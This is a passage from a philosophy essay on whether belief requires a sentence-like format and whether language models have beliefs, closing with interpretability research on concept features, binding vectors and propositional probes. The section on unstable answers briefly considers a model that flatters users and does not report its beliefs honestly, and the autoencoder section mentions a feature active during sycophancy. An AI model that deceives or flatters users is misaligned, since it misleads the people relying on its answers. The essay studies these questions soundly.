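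It is also possible for memories to be discrete at a higher level of description, even if every weight contributes to all of them. The pair (8, 2) can illustrate this too. Suppose these are two weights in Henry's memory, 5 is the code for the place where he left his keys, and 3 is the code for the place where he left his umbrella. He answers a question about the keys by adding the weights and halving the sum, and a question about the umbrella by subtracting and halving. Now take away the keys' contribution:

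$$(8,2) - 5 \times (1,1) = (3,-3)$$

Both weights have changed, but Henry has lost only one memory. He still gets 3 for the umbrella, but he now gets 0 for the keys. We can also say definitely that his memory of the keys didn't influence what he said about the umbrella, because it added 5 to each weight, and the subtraction cancels that out.

This shows that spreading information over many weights is compatible with propositional modularity. It doesn't show that Network A is discrete in the same way, because two weights can hold only two memories of this sort without interference, and Network A had to handle sixteen propositions with only four hidden units. One therefore has to examine a particular network to find out whether it has discrete states.

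Other philosophers reply that everyday talk of belief has no implications for how memory works internally. On their view, saying that Henry has forgotten where the keys are describes what he will now do, such as search the bedroom. An example from Ramsey and colleagues is harder to treat this way. Alice wants to send some emails and to talk to her research assistant, and she could do both at her office. She might go only because of the assistant, even though she would have gone for the emails if she hadn't wanted to see him. So what she would have done doesn't determine which desire moved her.

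Still, if psychologists discovered that there was no fact about which desire moved Alice, it would be more natural to conclude that people had been wrong about how desires work than that she didn't want to send emails or to see her assistant. Ramsey and colleagues recognise that a theory can be badly wrong about things that do exist, as Ptolemy's was about the planets. They admit that they have no general rule for telling such cases from cases like caloric, and call the decision a judgement call.

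Even if Ramsey and colleagues are right that beliefs must be discrete internal states, discreteness is a weaker requirement than sentence structure. They consider propositional modularity compatible with semantic networks as well as with models that store beliefs as strings of symbols. A believer whose memory consisted of separate maps might also meet the requirement.

### Six properties of a language of thought

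Fodor's critics often asked what, apart from having structure, would make a representation sentence-like. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues answer with six properties.

1. Discrete constituents: one can delete "square" from "That is a pink square object" and leave "pink" untouched. In a picture of a pink square, the same patch shows both the colour and the shape.
2. Role-filler independence: "John" is the same constituent whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John, and the role of lover is the same whoever fills it. On a map, by contrast, moving the marker for a tree also changes what the marker represents about the tree's location.
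3. Predicate–argument structure: "John smokes" applies a predicate, "smokes", to John, and the result is true or false.
4. Logical operators: separate symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if" can combine with any proposition.
5. Inferential promiscuity: a thinker can use the representation in many inferences, automatically and without the help of a language such as English. Clouseau's belief that the hotel is closed might lead him to suspect the butler, or to look for somewhere else to sleep.
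6. Abstract content: a symbol can stand for bottles in general, whereas a picture of a bottle has to give it some shape.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues claim that the six properties tend to occur together, so that finding one makes the others more likely, but not that a language of thought must have all six. They look for these properties in parts of the mind that seem least like language, such as vision. In experiments on visual memory, people can forget the colour of a book but remember whether it was open, which suggests separate constituents for the two features. People also sometimes attach one object's feature to another object, which would be easy to explain if the representation of the feature stayed the same when it moved.

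The properties also seem to matter in learning. In one experiment, researchers taught people invented words such as "wudsy", which might mean the tallest object that is either blue or green. Computer models with a full set of logical operators matched human learning better than models that relied on similarity to examples, and adding words like "all" and "some" improved the match.

Some critics doubt the evidence for a language of thought. In *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, Lupyan (2023) argues that people don't think as they would if their thoughts had discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators. He regards the hypothesis as a description of how human thought ought to work. Behaviour can also be hard to interpret. If an animal sees that one of two cups is empty and looks for food in the other, it may have reasoned "A or B; not A; so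 B", or it may have just avoided the empty cup.

The psychologist Fei Xu thinks that learning words may give infants' early representations a language-like format that they didn't have before. In her experiments with Susan Carey, infants saw a duck and a ball emerge one at a time from behind a screen. Twelve-month-olds used the difference between them to work out that there were two objects, but ten-month-olds didn't. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that, on their view, children can acquire some of the properties before others and learn new concepts along the way.

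If Xu is right, a ten-month-old may represent objects without a language of thought. It would be odd to conclude that she has no beliefs about where her toys are. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues don't conclude this, since their hypothesis is about which formats minds use. They note that a very simple neural network could express the proposition that John smokes with a single node. The node has no parts, so the vehicle lacks predicate–argument structure. If the network doesn't believe that John smokes, there must be some further reason.

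### Do language models think only by association?

*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) focuses more on how a system moves from one thought to another than on the format of the thoughts. Someone who believes that it rained last night may infer that the ground is wet, whereas the word "unscrupulous" may make her think of lawyers by association, without inferring anything about them. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager propose that if language models think, they probably think only by association.

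They distinguish inference from association by what can change each one. Suppose a diner eats poisoned lutefisk, a Norwegian fish dish, and vomits. Afterwards the smell makes her feel sick, even though she knows that the poison was to blame. Telling her this again won't help. She might get over it by smelling lutefisk many times without becoming ill, which psychologists call extinction, or through counterconditioning, which pairs the smell with something pleasant. If her reaction had depended on inferring that lutefisk is bad for her, learning about the poison should have changed it.

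Gottlieb and colleagues then look at ways to change what a language model does. They think further training on ordinary text resembles extinction. A model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" will lose that association as it is trained on a lot of text in which other words follow "sleep". They think training with human ratings resembles counterconditioning, because low scores discourage replies such as "That's a stupid question". They don't count adjusting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses the next token, because this has no direct connection with any particular step in thought.

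The remaining case is conversation. A user can tell a model that Baltimore isn't in Texas, and the model may then correct its answer, which looks like a response to a reason. Gottlieb and colleagues also grant that a model can work out new patterns in a conversation. Given that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, it can answer that 4 goes with 9, and they agree that this doesn't look much like associative learning. But they object that acting for a reason requires believing it. They take a model's beliefs to be encoded in its weights, which conversation doesn't change, so they conclude that nothing the user says can become one of the model's beliefs or reasons.

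This step is the weakest part of the argument. If a model behaves throughout a conversation as though it believed that the user's sister lives in Lyon, its storing this information in activations seems a poor reason to deny that it has the belief. Gottlieb and colleagues count occurrent judgements as thoughts, and Chalmers thinks that activations encode a network's occurrent attitudes. A correction from the user might therefore produce a judgement that serves as a reason, even if that judgement disappears when the conversation ends.

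Even if Gottlieb and colleagues are right, the consequences for belief depend on what the associations connect. If they connect only concepts, such as PARIS and FRANCE, they don't amount to a belief that Paris is in France. A model that represents Paris as being outside France could have the same link, because associating two concepts doesn't attribute anything to either. But Gottlieb and colleagues allow that associations could also connect states with full propositional structure. Those states might be beliefs, although their structure would play no part in how one leads to the next.

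A model might pass from the belief that there is snow in the mountains to the belief that the train will be late, purely because training has linked the two. If the railway then built a tunnel and a user explained that snow no longer affects the line, a model that made only associative transitions would keep expecting delays until further training weakened the link. Someone who thinks that beliefs must respond to evidence could deny on these grounds that language models have beliefs, though Gottlieb and colleagues don't deny it. A thought log for such a model could record that one thought prompted another, but not that the first was the model's reason for the second.

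### Belief in general and human thought

Something can help to explain how people have beliefs without being required for belief. Feathers help to explain how birds fly, but aeroplanes fly without them. The systematicity argument and the six properties offer explanations of how people have beliefs. They may give us good reason to expect inner sentences in people and some animals, and they would be relevant to a language model if it thought in similar ways, but they can't show that a system with a different format has no beliefs.

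The argument that content must be able to cause behaviour has a wider scope. If part of what we mean by belief is that it has effects because of its content, the argument applies to every believer. Propositional modularity also applies to every believer if Ramsey and colleagues are right about what people ordinarily mean by belief. But a believer could meet the causal requirement with something like an orrery, and could store functionally discrete beliefs as maps or across the weights of a network. Evans's condition may also apply to every thinker with concepts, but it concerns what the thinker can do.

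If associative thinking rules out belief, that is because beliefs must respond to reasons, and sentence-like states don't guarantee that they will. A model could contain the inner sentence "The train will be late" and keep producing it long after the tunnel work causing the delays had finished.

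## Can a system have beliefs whatever the format of its internal states?

If belief doesn't require inner sentences, perhaps it doesn't require any particular format. Interpretivists hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent is a good way to make sense of what it does. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, and perhaps to think and feel, in certain ways. On both views, internal states matter only because they produce the behaviour or the dispositions, and states in many formats might do that.

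### Writing in the brain

Daniel Dennett, the best-known interpretivist, examines the idea of inner sentences in "Brain Writing and Mind Reading", an essay in *Brainstorms* (1978). He imagines an art critic called Sam who promotes his son's paintings. Sam may think they are bad and promote them out of loyalty, or love may have blinded him to their faults. Either way, he will say the same things until he dies. A scientist might seem able to settle the question by matching Sam's brain states with the beliefs he admits to, working out the code and then reading off any belief he hides.

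Dennett has no proof that a scientist couldn't give someone a belief by writing a sentence into their brain, but he raises several difficulties. Suppose the scientist writes "I have an older brother living in Cleveland" into the brain of Tom, an only child. A friend in a bar asks Tom whether he has any siblings, and Tom mentions the brother. When the friend asks for the brother's name, Tom may be startled and take it back. Or he may say that he doesn't know the name, and insist that he is an only child with an older brother. The scientist hasn't given Tom the belief in either case. To do that, the scientist would have to add many other beliefs that fit with it.

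Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This is a milder case, because the change spread to some of the model's other answers but not all.

Storage is another difficulty. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand pieces of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. Dennett thinks he has more than a thousand beliefs about salt alone, including that it isn't green and that a grain of it is smaller than an elephant. Nobody stores all of these separately. A system could store a core of sentences and derive the rest, but the mechanism that derives them needs information about which sentences are relevant and what follows from what. If it stores this information as more sentences, it needs another mechanism to use those, and so on without end. Dennett concludes that the brain must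 store some of its information in a form other than sentences.

Defenders of inner sentences can accept this conclusion, since a computer's wiring makes its processor follow its most basic rules without looking them up. But the salt example is a further problem for them. If people believe that a grain of salt is smaller than an elephant before the question comes up, they can have a belief by being ready to reach the right conclusion, without storing a sentence for it.

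A stored sentence may also fail to be a belief. Dennett remembers a line from Chekhov's *Three Sisters*, in which a character reads in a journal that Balzac was married in Berditchev. If someone offered him a thousand dollars to say correctly where Balzac was married, he would answer Berditchev, but he doesn't count this among his beliefs.

His best-known example, from another essay in the same book, is about chess. The designer of one chess program criticised a rival program for thinking it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent who accepted it could plan to chase the queen around the board. But nothing in the rival program meant "I should get my queen out early". The tendency came from the way its rules worked together.

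To take what Dennett calls "the intentional stance" toward a system is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. On Stalnaker's definition, which Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) quote in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, to believe *P* is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if *P* and one's other beliefs were true. He defines desire in terms of belief in the same way, so an interpreter has to attribute the two together. More than one interpretation may then fit the system's behavior, but none of them depends on the format of its internal states.

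### Plaid dungarees

Eric Schwitzgebel defends a form of dispositionalism that does not rely on an interpreter. In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he argues that whether someone believes something depends only on "superficial" facts about them. He counts their behaviour and conscious experiences as superficial, but not their brain states or the low-level organisation of their mind.

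According to Schwitzgebel, to believe something is just to have certain dispositions to act, think and feel. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed, other things being equal, to say so if asked, to feel revolted when she sees a pair, and to think less of a friend's taste when the friend wears them. She may still keep quiet if the friend is proud of the purchase. On his view, being an extravert is likewise just being disposed to act, think and feel as extraverts do. Extraverts have brains that make them this way, but a creature with a very different brain and the same dispositions would be just as extraverted.

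He supports this with an imaginary alien whose internal organisation is as different from ours as possible. It sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils, and from then on behaves, thinks and feels just like a person who finds them hideous. Most people would naturally say that the alien believes the dungarees are hideous.

Schwitzgebel points out that if we insisted on saying the alien only "schmelieves" it, we would soon want a third word for what the alien and the human have in common, because that is what we need to know when choosing a birthday present for either of them. We would end up using the third word as we now use "believes".

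The alien example shows that people don't treat a familiar format as part of the meaning of "believes". But anyone who uses the example has to assume that a very different organisation could support all the same dispositions. Engineers and psychologists would have to investigate whether a system without anything sentence-like could handle every "if", "not" and "or" as we do, because imagining an alien can't settle that question.

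For Schwitzgebel, the main obstacle to belief in language models is consciousness. A system with no experiences would be an in-between case, with some of the dispositions that make up a belief but not others. To avoid waiting for an answer about consciousness, he introduces "belief\*", which requires only dispositions to behave and cognitive dispositions that one can define in terms of them. Roughly, a model believes\* that *P* if it

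- consistently says *P*, or something similar, when asked about it;
- often says things that fit with *P* when *P* is relevant to another question;
- rarely denies *P* or claims not to know;
- draws obvious conclusions from *P* and its other beliefs\* when they matter to what it is about to say; and
- continues to do all this unless it receives new evidence against *P*.

These conditions are deliberately vague, like those for being an extravert. In March 2025 he wrote that language models probably met them for the claim that Paris is the capital of France, but not for many less familiar facts. He also imagines a nursing robot that goes to the usual drawer for a patient's pills after someone has secretly moved them. It would be natural to say that the robot believes the pills are still there, and he expects people to stop pronouncing the asterisk.

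Krzysztof Posłajko objects that people ordinarily think of beliefs as stored states that cause behaviour. If there are no such states, he argues, belief reports can still be true, but our concept of belief is misleading and needs revision. Schwitzgebel replies that saying someone acted "because" she believed something is no evidence that the speaker has a stored cause in mind. A glass can break because it is fragile, and fragility is a disposition. He thinks the everyday concept includes both the idea of a stored cause and the idea of a disposition, which leaves us free to develop the more useful one.

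The reply works for "because", but it doesn't address the case of Alice, who had two reasons to go to her office and may have gone for only one. She was disposed to go for either reason, so her dispositions to act don't determine which one she acted on. Schwitzgebel could appeal to what she was thinking as she left, though people sometimes leave the house without thinking about why.

### What the numbers measure

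Davidson and Matthews compare propositions to the numbers people use in measurement. Only some facts about numbers correspond to facts about what we measure. Three is prime, for example, but a parcel that weighs three kilograms needn't contain anything prime.

Suppose three baths are at 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius. The formula for converting to Fahrenheit is

$$F = 1.8\,C + 32$$

so the same baths are at 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The order of the numbers is the same on both scales, and it corresponds to which bath is hotter. The gaps are equal on both scales too (10 and 10, or 18 and 18), and this also corresponds to something, since the second bath is as much hotter than the first as the third is than the second. But 20 is twice 10, while 68 is only 1.36 times 50. Being "twice as hot" in Celsius therefore tells us nothing about the baths. All three Celsius figures end in zero,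 and that tells us nothing either.

When we attribute beliefs, we use propositions in place of numbers and logical relations in place of "greater than". For example, "There are two cups in the cupboard" entails "There is at least one cup in the cupboard". Someone who believes the first will usually act as if the second were true, such as by going to the cupboard when she wants a cup. So the entailment corresponds to something about her, but the number of words in the English sentence doesn't.

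Ratios between credences can be meaningful, unlike ratios between Celsius temperatures. If a ticket pays one pound when it rains, someone with a credence of 0.8 in rain should be willing to pay up to 80 pence for it, twice as much as someone with a credence of 0.4.

The dispute about format is then about whether the grammatical structure of the sentence is more like the order of the numbers or more like the final zeros. Fodor thought that it corresponded to something in the believer. He could be right, but the analogy means he needs evidence for the correspondence, as a physicist would need evidence that ratios of temperatures are meaningful. Physicists found such evidence, and they now use a scale that starts at absolute zero, on which ratios are meaningful. They also discovered that the temperature of a gas depends on the motion of its molecules, which nobody could have learned from the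 numerals on a thermometer. Similarly, psychologists might find sentence-like states behind human beliefs, and interpretability researchers might find something else behind a model's.

The analogy between measuring temperature with numbers and measuring beliefs with propositions is weak in two ways. First, people often fail to draw the conclusions that their beliefs entail, so the logical relations between propositions correspond only roughly to relations between beliefs. Second, beliefs can be false, and temperature has no equivalent of this. Someone who accepts the analogy can say that a belief is false when the proposition that measures it is false. But they then need a good reason for choosing that proposition, because another choice might have made the belief true.

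### One map and many beliefs

Lewis and Stalnaker suggest that a person's beliefs, taken together, are more like a map of the world than a set of stored sentences, one for each belief. A map with 100 landmarks fixes the distances between all 4,950 pairs of them. People could report a separate belief about each distance, and thousands more about directions, although the mapmaker drew only 100 dots. Lewis called "beliefs" a bogus plural, and compared having beliefs to having the blues or the mumps. On this view, it would be a mistake to ask exactly how many beliefs someone has about salt.

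This also helps explain Tom's difficulty with the brother in Cleveland. If Tom's information about his relatives is like a family tree, the scientist can't add an older brother and leave Tom an only child, because both facts come from the same part of the tree.

Inconsistent beliefs are hard to represent with a map, however. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. No single map can show all three. He proposed that his beliefs were divided into fragments, each of them consistent, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. In effect, he had more than one map. This seems to describe correctly how people get muddled, but it means we have to know which map someone is using before we can predict what she will do.

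The opposite problem is that a map may settle more than its owner believes. Residents of eighteenth-century Königsberg wondered whether they could take a single walk that crossed each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. In 1736, Leonhard Euler proved that they couldn't. No city with the layout they had in mind allows such a walk, so if they believed everything that their mental maps settled, they already believed what Euler proved. Stalnaker could say that they had the information but hadn't put it together in a way that answered the question. That is plausible, but it makes belief depend on what a person can infer from the map as well as on what the map shows.

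Elisabeth Camp takes the comparison with maps more literally. In "Thinking with Maps" (2007), she argues that maps have their own rules of combination, so a creature that thought in maps could recombine their parts systematically. If it could represent the church as north of the school, it could also represent the school as north of the church. Its thought would have the sort of systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted, without being made of sentences.

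The maps Camp describes are a representational format with its own strengths and limits. Lewis and Stalnaker compare beliefs to maps mainly to describe how the content of someone's beliefs fits together, and a brain or a network might hold that content in many formats. Concluding from their comparison that all believers have inner maps would only replace one format requirement with another.

### Taking everyday reports literally

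Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's *Going Whole Hog* (2025) starts from the ordinary observation that language models answer questions and make suggestions, rather than from a theory of belief. Goldstein and Levinstein describe this as a direct argument for beliefs and desires, in contrast with their own method of testing models against existing theories. If a model answers a question about when the pharmacy closes, it presumably knows when the pharmacy closes, and if it knows this, it believes it. Cappelen and Dever defend such descriptions against the charge that they are metaphor or pretence.

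The argument depends mostly on its first step. A pocket calculator answers sums, and a sign on a pharmacy door answers the question of when the pharmacy closes, but few people would conclude that either knows anything. A sceptic can say that language models answer questions only in this weaker sense. Cappelen and Dever can point out that a model, unlike a sign, also takes follow-up questions, corrects misunderstandings and suggests another pharmacy. This is a good reply, but it relies on the same patterns of behaviour that interpretivists and dispositionalists appeal to.

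Chalmers also denies that propositional interpretability requires a language of thought, or a system in which beliefs and desires play a fundamental role. A neural network might have attitudes without being built around them. Even if people turn out to be like this, attitudes will still be central to how we explain one another. But he expects any system with beliefs and desires to tend to do what it believes will bring about what it desires, since this is plausibly part of what believing and desiring are.

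Unlike Davidson, Chalmers lets the interpreter look inside the system. What a state represents may depend on the information it carries and how the system uses it, and researchers can study both in a network's activations. He can therefore deny that beliefs require a particular format without saying that only behaviour matters. This difference matters for a famous objection to interpretivism.

### The machine with every answer

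*Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) discusses a machine imagined by Ned Block that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Suppose a conversation of a given length has only finitely many sensible openings, finitely many sensible replies to each, and so on until the end. The programmers list every possible conversation in advance. Whatever the user types, the machine finds the conversation so far in the list and prints the next line. It could talk sensibly about anything, but Block thought it obviously wouldn't be intelligent.

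No one could build a machine that lists every sensible conversation. With only 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 40 turns, the list would contain 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But if belief is only a matter of behaving the right way, such a machine would have beliefs. Schwitzgebel accepts that behaviourists and interpretivists have to say the same of a solid lump of balsa wood that always acts like a believer. His own view gives a less definite result, because the machine may have no conscious experiences, though it could probably meet his conditions for belief\*.

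Grzankowski thinks the example shows that it matters how a system carries out a task. He compares the machine with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof but was responding to unintended cues from people who knew the answers. A patient whose leg jerks when the doctor taps his knee may move it in the same way as one who kicks the doctor in revenge, but only the second kicks because of what he thinks.

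He uses Dretske's account of representation to explain this "because." Suppose an animal has an internal state that reliably occurs when there is fruit overhead. At first the state does nothing useful. When it happens to make the animal reach up, the animal gets the fruit, and over time the state comes to control reaching. It now controls reaching because it indicates fruit, and on Dretske's account this makes it represent fruit. The programmers of Block's machine wrote each of its replies, and no state of the machine came to control those replies because of what the state indicated about the world.

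This is a good objection to the claim that only behaviour matters, but it doesn't support a format requirement. Block's machine consists almost entirely of sentences, but it has no state that it uses for more than one purpose. If one person asks where the Eiffel Tower is and another asks which city to fly to in order to see it, the machine takes its replies from unconnected parts of its list, so an error in one would not affect the other. A system in which a single map or pattern of activations guided both replies would be much more like a believer. Dretske's account would also allow the animal's state to have any format that can perform its function.

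An interpretivist might also answer that Block's machine is too unrealistic to matter. Any system small enough to exist has to reuse its states to converse about everything, so a real system that behaves like a believer probably has the right sort of organisation inside. This answer is reasonable for long, unpredictable conversations but weaker for short tests, because a language model may have memorised the answers to common questions and be working like a small version of Block's machine. So even interpretivists have reason to ask a model new questions, and perhaps to examine how it works inside.

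### Answers that change with the question

Goldstein and Levinstein note that small changes in a question's wording can make the language models people actually use behave very differently. They regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If a model doesn't stick to any view or goal for long, an interpreter may have nothing to attribute to it.

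In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model answered iron, which it said was element 27. It then listed iron as element 26 and cobalt as element 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Newer models may well get this question right, but the example shows the kind of inconsistency an interpreter has to deal with.

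Goldstein and Levinstein consider the response that each conversation involves a different agent. A model that writes poetry on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday would be two agents with different goals, and it makes sense to explain each one's behaviour by its own beliefs and desires. This might work for goals, but it doesn't help with the question about manganese, where the model contradicted itself within a single answer.

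They also suggest that the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and stable beliefs that it doesn't always report honestly. Different answers would then be evidence that the model lies, not that it lacks beliefs. That could explain why a model praises a poem to its author and criticises it to a rival, but it is hard to see whom the model was trying to please by saying iron. An interpretivist who uses this response also needs some other behaviour that reveals what the model really believes, or the hidden belief will explain nothing. Goldstein and Levinstein think the problem is easier for people who take beliefs to be internal representations, because researchers have such good access to a model's internals.

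Lewis's idea of fragmented beliefs suggests another response. He went on believing inconsistent things about Nassau Street because he drew on different beliefs in different situations, and different prompts might likewise lead a model to draw on different beliefs. But when a model's answers depend entirely on the wording of the prompt, they may be so unstable that it is better to follow Chalmers and say that the model makes different judgements at different times and has no settled belief.

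The case for stable beliefs is stronger for agents that write software. Goldstein and Levinstein describe agents that break a large task into parts, write code, run tests and change their plans when the tests fail. It is natural to say that such an agent believes there is a bug in a certain file. Goldstein and Levinstein also advise caution, because the user sets the agent's goals and the agents they describe start every session with no memory of the last one. The first reason isn't much of an objection to belief, since an employee can form beliefs while pursuing goals that her employer has set. The second limits how long the beliefs last, but a person with severe memory loss can still believe that it is raining.

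The stability of a system's beliefs depends on how the system is organised and has little to do with format. A system that stored its beliefs as English sentences would still be unstable if it retrieved a different sentence each time someone rephrased the question. To be stable, it would need to find and use the same information across different questions.

### Two ways to believe "p or q"

The last objection is that two systems can count as having the same belief and still differ in ways that matter for prediction. Chalmers notes in connection with thought logs that a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*". For example, *p* could be "The clinic opens on Saturdays" and *q* could be "The clinic opens on Sundays", and two neural networks could both output that the clinic opens on Saturdays or Sundays.

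The first network learned that the clinic opens at weekends separately from learning that it opens on Saturdays, perhaps from a notice. The second learned only that the clinic opens on Saturdays, and infers that it opens at weekends when someone asks. Both networks say that the clinic opens on Saturdays (*p*) and that it opens on Saturdays or Sundays (*p* or *q*). Suppose a user then tells them that the clinic has stopped opening on Saturdays. The second network has no reason left to think that the clinic opens at weekends, but the first may conclude that it must open on Sundays. Nobody could have predicted this difference from a thought log that recorded only "believes that *p* or *q*" for each network.

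Dispositionalists can reply that the networks were already disposed to respond differently to the user's news. We can even describe this difference in terms of attitudes, since before the news the first network had a high credence in *q* on the supposition that *p* was false, and the second did not. The log was inadequate because it was too short. Chalmers suggests recording more in any case, including a system's reasons and the internal mechanisms responsible for each attitude ("mechanism logging").

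The example does make it harder to say what counts as a belief. Inferring "*p* or *q*" from *p* takes one easy step, but it took a great mathematician to get from a map of Königsberg to Euler's result. One could count only what a system can work out with little computation, but any exact limit on the amount would be arbitrary. Dispositionalists can accept a vague limit, as they do with extraversion. But predicting what a network will do in a tenth of a second, or after an engineer has changed some of its weights, still requires knowing what it stores and what it has to compute.

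The two networks could store all their information in the same format, so the difference between them doesn't show that belief requires a particular format. Format can still affect what a system can easily work out, and so what it is disposed to do. For example, a delivery robot that stores its routes as a map should be good at judging distances but bad at using the information that one of two streets is closed when nobody knows which.

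## In what format do language models represent facts?

The designers of a delivery robot can choose to store its routes as a map, but nobody chooses the format in which a language model represents facts, because training sets the weights automatically. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment how the model represents what it has read or learned. They know more about how models represent single concepts than about how models combine concepts into something that could be true or false.

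### Concepts as directions

A single number in a model's activations rarely corresponds to one thing a person would recognise, because each number helps to represent many concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed proportions among the numbers. Suppose that a model's activations had only two numbers, and that the direction for "bridge" was (0.6, 0.8). To find out how much "bridge" an activation contains, one multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results:

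$$(3,4)\cdot(0.6,0.8) = 1.8 + 2.4 \times \tfrac{4}{3} = 5 \qquad (4,-3)\cdot(0.6,0.8) = 2.4 - 2.4 = 0$$

Both activations use both numbers, but only the first contains any "bridge".

A sparse autoencoder finds such directions without anyone choosing the concepts in advance. It learns to reproduce an activation vector after passing it through a middle layer in which almost every unit must be zero. Each unit in that layer corresponds to one direction. In 2024, researchers applied the 34-million-unit autoencoder that Chalmers discusses to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. It described each vector of over 10,000 numbers with only about 100 active units.

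One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in text and in pictures. When the researchers amplified it, the model wrote about the bridge constantly. The unit therefore carries information about the bridge and affects what the model writes. It matches the bridge only approximately, since other bridges can activate it too. Coverage is also incomplete, with just over half of London's 32 boroughs seeming to have units of their own. Another unit was active when the model was being sycophantic, but Chalmers points out that one can flatter people without having the concept of flattery.

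The autoencoder results show that researchers can turn a model's concepts up or down one at a time, but not how the model combines them. We would expect separate concepts if the model thought in something like sentences, but a map-like format could have them too, since maps use separate symbols for churches, schools and so on.

### Why a list of concepts is not a proposition

A list of active concepts such as *kill* and *humans* is not enough to distinguish "Kill humans" from "Don't kill humans". Adding *not* to the list doesn't solve the problem, because "Feed humans, don't kill them" and "Kill humans, don't feed them" involve the same concepts, but only the second calls for killing humans.

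The same thing happens without negation. A list containing *Pete*, *Ann*, *loves*, *jam* and *pie* fits both "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie" and "Pete loves pie and Ann loves jam" equally well. With seven people and seven foods, such a list fits all 5,040 ways to give each person a different favourite.

A model could avoid the problem by having a separate unit for every proposition, but it would soon run out of units. Among 6,000 people, there are almost 36 million propositions of the form "*x* loves *y*" about two different people, more than the 34 million units in the autoencoder. Chalmers allows that a few units may correspond to whole propositions, such as one that seems to indicate that a piece of code is unsafe. But he rules out the possibility that a model encodes all propositions this way, so it must have some means of combining concepts.

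### Keeping Bob with Thailand

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied how language models keep track of which entities go together. They gave LLaMA-30b short passages saying, for instance, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and then asked which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", the model has to associate Bob with Thailand, which psychologists call binding. Since the pairs change from passage to passage, the model must track them in its activations rather than in its weights.

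Feng and Steinhardt's hypothesis was that the model adds a marker to the activations for each person and each country, and that the two members of a pair get matching markers:

$$Z_{\text{Alice}} = f(\text{Alice}) + b_0 \qquad Z_{\text{France}} = g(\text{France}) + c_0$$

$$Z_{\text{Bob}} = f(\text{Bob}) + b_1 \qquad Z_{\text{Thailand}} = g(\text{Thailand}) + c_1$$

Here *Z* is the activation at each word, and *f* and *g* give the vectors for the person and the country themselves. The markers *b*₀ and *c*₀ belong to the first pair, and *b*₁ and *c*₁ to the second. Feng and Steinhardt call these markers binding vectors. When someone asks about Bob, the model looks for the country whose marker matches his.

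To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference *c*₁ − *c*₀ from 500 samples, added it to the activation for the first country and subtracted it from the activation for the second. If the hypothesis is right, this swaps the countries' markers without changing the countries themselves, so the model should now put Alice in Bangkok. Accuracy, judged by the original passage, fell from 99 per cent to 0 for the first person and from 100 to 3 per cent for the second. Swapping the people's markers had the same effect. When they swapped both sets, Alice's marker matched France's again, and accuracy returned to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference, so the drop wasn't just a result of damaging the activations.

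The markers also seem to be largely independent of subject matter. In passages with three pairs, where guessing would give 33 per cent, the model scored 88 per cent with markers estimated from other passages about capitals, 80 per cent with markers from passages about fruit, 71 per cent with those from passages about coloured shapes, and only 47 per cent with those from biographies. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the two families they studied, but a model used a different method for one question-answering task.

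These results are good evidence for something like discrete constituents, because one can change the country or its binding vector without changing the other. But the mechanism differs from Smolensky's tensor products, which multiply a vector for each thing by a vector for its role. A binding vector only shows which pair something belongs to. In "John loves Mary", matching binding vectors would show that John and Mary go together, but the model would still need to represent who loves whom. That problem didn't arise in the experiment because it paired people with countries, and only the person could be the one living in the other.

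The markers also vary continuously, unlike words such as "Alice" and "Bob", which have no word halfway between them. Feng and Steinhardt made new markers by mixing the old ones in different proportions, and many of these worked too. As two markers came closer together, the model's accuracy fell towards 50 per cent, as if it could no longer distinguish the pairs.

### Reading "Greg lives in Italy"

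With Stuart Russell, Feng and Steinhardt then used binding to read whole propositions from a model's activations. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, gave a model called Tulu-2-13b passages about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. They took activations from the twentieth of its 40 layers. Suppose that a passage says that Greg lives in Italy and Laura lives in Peru. The procedure works like this:

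1. A name probe has one direction for each name. At every token, it measures how much of each direction the activation contains and reports the name with the highest score, or nothing if all the scores are too low. It finds Greg and Laura.
2. A country probe does the same for countries and finds Italy and Peru.
3. The procedure compares the binding information at "Italy" with that at each name. The match with Greg is closer, so it pairs Italy with Greg.
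4. It outputs LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

In the last step, the procedure infers "LivesIn" from the fact that Italy is a country, not from the activations. This works because a country in these passages is always where somebody lives. If a passage said that Greg had never lived in Italy, the procedure would still output LivesIn(Greg, Italy), as long as the probes detected both words and paired them. The procedure can identify whether Italy goes with Greg or with Laura, but it doesn't detect negation, so it can't distinguish "Kill humans" from "Don't kill humans".

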